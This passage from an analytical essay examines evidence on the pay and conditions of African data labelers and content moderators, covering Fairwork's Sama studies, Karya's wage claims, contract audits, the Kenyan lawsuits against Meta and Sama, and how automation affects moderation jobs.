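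The drop from 5 to 3 may not mean that conditions got worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave credit for promises, but in 2025 it counted only what Sama had put into practice. Sama also arranged most of the 2023 interviews, which probably made the results look better. In 2025 Sama refused access to its sites, and Fairwork found its 32 workers partly through unions and worker groups, which may have made the results look worse. Fairwork found unpaid overtime and insecure contracts both times, so those findings seem the most reliable.

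The trial and the Fairwork studies are compatible. A job can raise someone's income by a third or more and still leave them borrowing money at the end of the month, as workers in both Fairwork studies described. Which fact matters more depends on whether the pay is compared with unemployment in Nairobi or with what the client could afford.

### Karya and the "20 times" claim

Okolo and Tano offer Karya, an Indian data company, as an example of how to do better. They write that it pays rural Indians 20 times the minimum wage and gives them royalties on the data they produce. DRK Foundation, a philanthropic funder, also describes Karya's rate of $5 an hour as nearly 20 times the Indian minimum.

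That is true only against the lowest available benchmark. According to the hiring company Wisemonk, India has a national floor of 178 rupees a day, but it is only advisory. Karya's $5 an hour is 455 rupees at the exchange rate NDTV uses, so an eight-hour day would pay 3,640 rupees, just over 20 times that floor. Karya's rate is a bit less than five times the central government's rate for unskilled work, which Wisemonk puts at $1.08 an hour, and about six to eight times the regional minimums of 462 to 652 rupees a day that India Briefing lists. This is still excellent pay, and a good deal more than Sama's, in a country where wages are also low.

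But there isn't much work. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports 134,565 workers on its platform, up from about 50,000 a year earlier, and $3.2 million in wages since the company began. That averages $24 per person, or less than five hours of work at $5 an hour. Some have earned far more, including a data validator in Assam who has made $1,500. But the average Karya worker has earned in total about a tenth of what Sama's lowest-paid Kenyan employee earns in one month.

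Karya's model has grown quickly as a source of extra income but has not yet proved able to replace a job. It has projects under way in Kenya and Ethiopia and a pilot in South Africa, though Karya doesn't report what workers there earn. Much of its work is recording speech in languages that AI companies have little data for, and foundations pay for some of it. A firm that competes on price for work such as drawing boxes around cars in images would find it harder to pay the same rate.

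### Local knowledge

Okolo and Tano also argue that treating workers better would improve the data. A moderator who knows the local slang can recognize a threat that an outsider or an automated system would miss, and people from different cultures express sarcasm differently. Clients waste this knowledge when they impose fixed categories from their own country.

The article gives the example of clients who ask workers in other countries to sort people into American racial categories that don't match local ones. It doesn't describe a particular project, but the word "Asian" illustrates how this could go wrong. In Kenya, it usually means a person of Indian or Pakistani descent, while many Americans would think first of someone Chinese or Korean. A Kenyan labeler who used the local meaning would produce labels that the client misread. One who followed the American instructions would have to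 guess what an American would see, and the dataset would record that guess as a fact about the person.

The evidence that a labeler's background matters is more mixed than the article suggests. Okolo and Tano cite a 2016 study in which Aditya Joshi and colleagues asked Indian annotators to label American posts for sarcasm. The annotators had trouble with unfamiliar names and situations, but their labels did not make a sarcasm classifier significantly worse. The study covered only one task, and judgments about race or offensiveness may well depend more on where the labeler comes from.

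Kenyans who moderate Swahili posts have local knowledge that clients can't easily buy elsewhere, which should strengthen their case for higher pay. But the OpenAI passages appear to have come from all over the internet, so local knowledge would have helped little with most of them. Those labelers needed someone to answer their questions. Perrigo found a document in which one of them asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark a story as sexual violence when the victim's consent became ambiguous partway through, but it contains no reply.

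## 2025 to 2026: subcontracting, legal responsibility and automation

By October 2025, Okolo was writing less about what data workers earn and more about who is responsible for their working conditions. Du and Okolo argue that some technology companies exploit the confusion that subcontracting creates. The technology company can say it never hired the workers, and the outsourcing firm can say it only does what its client asks.

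Many workers don't know who the client is. Du and Okolo give the example of Remotasks, whose Kenyan labelers didn't know that it belonged to Scale AI. Workers in that position can't complain to the parent company or find out which products their work goes into. According to *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them.

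Du and Okolo doubt that lawsuits can solve this. They call pursuing one company at a time a "whack-a-mole approach" and want regional and national rules instead.

### The article's evidence

The article attributes an estimate of 150 to 430 million "data laborers" to the World Bank. This appears to be the Bank's 2023 estimate of all online gig workers, including freelance designers, programmers and translators. It is therefore far too high as a count of labelers and moderators, and it wasn't meant to include employees of firms like Sama. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics on data workers in Africa.

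Fairwork's survey of over 700 workers also covers online labor platforms in general. Du and Okolo report that none of the 15 platforms did better than the "bare minimum" on Fairwork's five standards. Fairwork gives a point only when it has evidence that a company meets the standard, so a company can score low because it shared no evidence as well as because it treats workers badly. Fairwork's separate studies of Sama are a better guide to outsourcing firms.

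Equidem, which investigates labor abuses, surveyed 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya and counted 60 incidents of psychological harm, including depression, panic attacks and post-traumatic stress disorder. One person can report several incidents, so the count doesn't mean that 79% of the workers were harmed. Du and Okolo don't explain how Equidem chose the 76, so the sample may overrepresent workers with complaints, as may Fairwork's 2025 interviews at Sama. The survey is decent evidence that the harm extends beyond Sama's OpenAI project, but it can't show how common the harm is.

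The former moderator in the article who read up to 700 texts a day appears to be Mophat Okinyi, who worked on that same OpenAI project, so this isn't a new case. Du and Okolo write that in Africa and parts of Asia it is "not uncommon" to work up to 20 hours a day. Some people may have worked such hours, but that seems unlikely to be common among employees on fixed shifts.

### A map and 81 questionnaires

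Pidoux and colleagues tried to map the supply chain. Members of the African Content Moderators Union listed companies they knew, including some that had changed their names, and the team then collected office locations and clients from company websites. They found 17 firms. Ten currently operate in Africa, together covering 43 of its 55 countries, while others, such as Toloka AI, hire Africans remotely without a local office.

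The 43 countries are the ones where these firms do business. Many of the firms also run call centers, so some of those countries may have no data work. The company sizes are also unreliable. For example, the paper lists Africashore, an outsourcing firm, as having just over three million employees.

The union also sent a questionnaire through its network, and 81 people answered at least part of it. Seventy-eight had been content moderators, and 67 were unemployed. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya. The questionnaire is best read as a survey of former moderators in Kenya, and the authors don't claim that it is representative.

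Of the 63 people who answered the question about contracts, 15 had contracts shorter than three months. Fourteen of those had worked for Sama, which fits what Fairwork heard from Sama's workers. Another seven had no contract. Among those who answered the question about problems at work, 86% reported high emotional stress, 83% feared reprisals for speaking up and 75% lacked psychological support. Asked about their hours, 61% said they worked more than eight a day. That was the highest option, so the survey doesn't show how much longer they worked.

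The paper reports that 72% of respondents earned $500 a month or less, but this figure leaves out the five people who earned under $100. Including them raises the share to 81%.

The answers also show how unclear the employment relationship can be. When asked which companies they had worked for, 15 of 68 people named Facebook or Meta, and four of those 15 named no outsourcing firm.

### What the contracts called the work

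The audit by Tighanimine and colleagues is the study of missing contracts that James Oyange co-wrote. European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them. This right can apply to a company with a European office even when the person lives elsewhere. Teleperformance, which now includes Majorel, has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has offices in the Netherlands.

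Five workers sent requests, three to Teleperformance and two to Sama. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025 and required repeated follow-ups. Teleperformance replied from a no-reply address, and one of its messages contained a broken link. Four of the five eventually received a contract or a letter setting out their terms.

Teleperformance told one worker at hiring that the job was only translation, but the worker ended up moderating content. The job title in the contract was "Swahili customer service representative". A Sama document describing another worker's duties referred to helping "our community", but didn't include the words "content moderation" or mention traumatic material. A worker who later needs treatment or wants compensation may find it harder to connect an illness to a job described this way.

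Sama twice renewed one worker's contract for a year, then for one week, then for three months. Its confidentiality agreements lasted five years after a worker left and covered information about employees and the company's operations. A moderator who told a union organizer about working hours or targets could have been breaking the agreement.

With only five workers, all of whom had already spoken publicly about their conditions, the audit can't show what is typical. But the wording comes from the companies' own documents, not from anyone's memory. The audit supports Du and Okolo's point about opacity and extends it to contracts, some of which didn't accurately describe the worker's job.

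### Who employed Meta's moderators?

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, union busting and inadequate mental health support. In January 2023 Sama announced it would cut its moderation jobs, and that March a group of moderators, which grew to about 185, also sued. They called the layoffs a sham and said Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

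Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction. Its lawyer argued that Meta had no real or virtual presence in Kenya, since one of the companies sued was American and the other Irish. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, answered that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. Kenya's Court of Appeal set out both arguments in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024).

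It is harder to settle who employed the moderators. Their contracts named Sama, which accepted that it was their employer and said its own managers tracked their work. In June 2023 a labor court judge, Byram Ongaya, nevertheless treated Meta as the main employer and Sama as its agent. According to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, this was partly because the moderators reviewed posts in Facebook's own software.

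Ongaya ordered the companies to stop the layoffs and provide proper psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling" until the trial. The companies objected that the judge had decided the central question before hearing the evidence. Sama's lawyer added that the moderators had produced only one medical report, for insomnia, as Kenya's Court of Appeal recorded in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024).

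In December 2023 another judge found that Meta had not deliberately defied an order to pay the moderators' wages, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). On September 20, 2024, the Court of Appeal let both cases against Meta go ahead but lifted the order to keep the moderators in their jobs. Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, reports that the judges thought it unfair to issue such orders before hearing the companies. They left the unfair dismissal claim to the trial court, according to TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* (2024). Nothias's overview doesn't mention that the court lifted the order, and this omission makes the moderators' position look stronger than it is.

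The cases have moved slowly since. The labor court refused to pause the moderators' case while Meta prepared an appeal to the Supreme Court, as Mwananchi reported in *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. It then postponed rulings due on February 12, 2026, according to Capital FM (2026). On April 22 it ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination, and refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) describes this as clearing the way for a full hearing. The courts have ruled that the moderators can sue Meta, but have not yet decided at trial whether Meta employed them or broke the law.

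Reports differ widely on the size of the claim. TechCabal and ABC News, in *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, put it at $1.6 billion, while Mwananchi puts it at 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million. Nothias attributes the figure of 1.6 billion to a different case against Meta, over hate speech in Ethiopia, so some of the reports may have confused the two.

More than four years without a trial judgment supports Du and Okolo's doubts about lawsuits, but they may underrate what a single case can do. If a Kenyan court ruled that a client which controls outsourced work is an employer, other outsourced workers could use the same argument. The ruling would not apply in Ghana, where Du and Okolo note that moderators working for Majorel have made similar complaints, or to platform workers who have no employer.

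### Sama's 2026 layoffs and the unions

In April 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 staff in Nairobi after losing work for Meta. Sama said it had tried to keep the contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). As in 2023, the jobs depended on Meta's business, but Sama had to give the notices.

Sama issued the redundancy notices under Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which requires severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service. For someone on Sama's lowest 2025 salary, that minimum is roughly $120 per year of service. People on successive short contracts may also struggle to show how many full years they have worked. The employer owes the severance, which is one practical reason it matters whether Meta could also count as an employer.

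That August, 30 former workers sued Meta and Sama in a new case. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) calls them moderators, but at least some labeled data to train AI, including video from Meta's smart glasses. One man said that everything on his screen on his first day was sexual, and that he was given a confidentiality agreement to sign when he protested. He linked his dismissal to a leak about the project, but Sama has attributed the redundancies to the lost contract. No court has tested these claims.

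Workers have also organized. Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*, dates the African Content Moderators Union to 2023. Du and Okolo mention Kenya's Data Labelers Association and a global alliance of moderators' unions. These groups have publicized conditions and helped produce research, but bargaining with an employer is harder from outside the company. All five union members who co-wrote the map and the audit had left the companies they described, and they say their contracts ended because of their advocacy.

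A separate Kenyan ruling could help. It allows outsourced workers to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. But a union still has to negotiate such an agreement, which is difficult when most of the workforce could be gone within a year.

### The demands and existing law

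Du and Okolo want regional bodies such as the African Union to adopt binding rules on data workers' rights. Common rules would partly answer the objection that clients will move to a neighboring country, although clients could still go to India or the Philippines. The African Union also has much less power than the European Union to make its members change their labor laws.

Several of the article's legal models are about gig platforms. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive protects people who do platform work in the EU, so it wouldn't cover a labeler in Nairobi. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labor standards, decided in June 2025 to work toward a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it.

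Platform rules also don't solve the problem in the Meta cases. Sama's staff were already employees under Kenyan law, but they lacked a clear claim against the client. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Du and Okolo also cite, companies should deal with abuses by their suppliers, but the principles are not binding. A rule making client and contractor jointly liable for wages and health care would address subcontracting more directly.

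Kenya's government may not want client companies such as Meta to be liable for claims by outsourced workers. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2024 proposed making the outsourcing firm alone liable for claims by its employees. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. In November 2026, The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

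Du and Okolo also call for proper mental health care. Meta, Sama and Majorel told the court that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health, but the moderators said in court papers that their medical cover was about 50,000 shillings, or less than $400. Ongaya's order for psychiatric care came closest to what Du and Okolo want, but the appeal judges criticized it too.

Workers would need to be able to switch to less harmful tasks without a pay cut. Sama's OpenAI labelers earned a bonus for explicit material, so switching could have cost them almost a third of their income. Du and Okolo also want data workers on company oversight boards, with real authority. This would let workers raise problems directly with the client, but a worker on a three-month contract would need protection from dismissal before criticizing anyone.

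### Automation

Du and Okolo want software to handle some of the worst material without replacing the workers. For example, it could blur violent images before a person opens them or remove known child abuse images. They worry that companies will instead use automation to cut jobs in poorer countries.

These aims can conflict. Suppose ten moderators review 10,000 reported posts a day, including 1,000 graphic ones, so each sees 100 graphic posts. If software removes 900 of those, each moderator sees only ten, and there is still work for nine or ten people. But if the software clears 8,000 harmless posts instead, the company needs only two moderators, and each sees 500 graphic posts. The second system would save more money but make the remaining jobs much worse. Blurring avoids this problem because it changes what moderators see without removing their tasks.

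Du and Okolo again point to local slang, such as Kenya's Swahili-based Sheng, to argue that software can't replace moderators entirely. They cite a leaked Facebook document as showing that the company's systems wrongly flagged or removed nonviolent Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the posts removed were harmless, since otherwise Facebook would have been deleting most Arabic posts.

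These failures come from older systems, so they are weak evidence about AI in 2026. Current language models can compare a post with written rules and handle many more languages, but that doesn't show that they can interpret Sheng or a new ethnic insult in Amharic well enough to moderate without human review. A sensible test would give models and local moderators the same recent posts in each language and compare their mistakes.

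The immediate cause of the recent job losses at Sama was a change in Meta's contracts, so they are not clear evidence of automation either. When Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in 2023, Majorel hired other people to do that work. By 2026 some of Sama's staff were labeling video for Meta's AI, so demand had partly shifted from moderation to training data. Then Meta's contract ended. Automation may well reduce this work later.

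Human moderators might add the most in African languages, but Pidoux and colleagues argue that platforms spend little on these languages and use African workers mainly to serve English-speaking markets. The petitioners in the Ethiopian case allege that Facebook amplified hate during the Tigray war, including posts about Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed outside his home in 2021. They want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the local languages and politics. In the separate case over working conditions in Nairobi, one former moderator says he reviewed videos from the same war.
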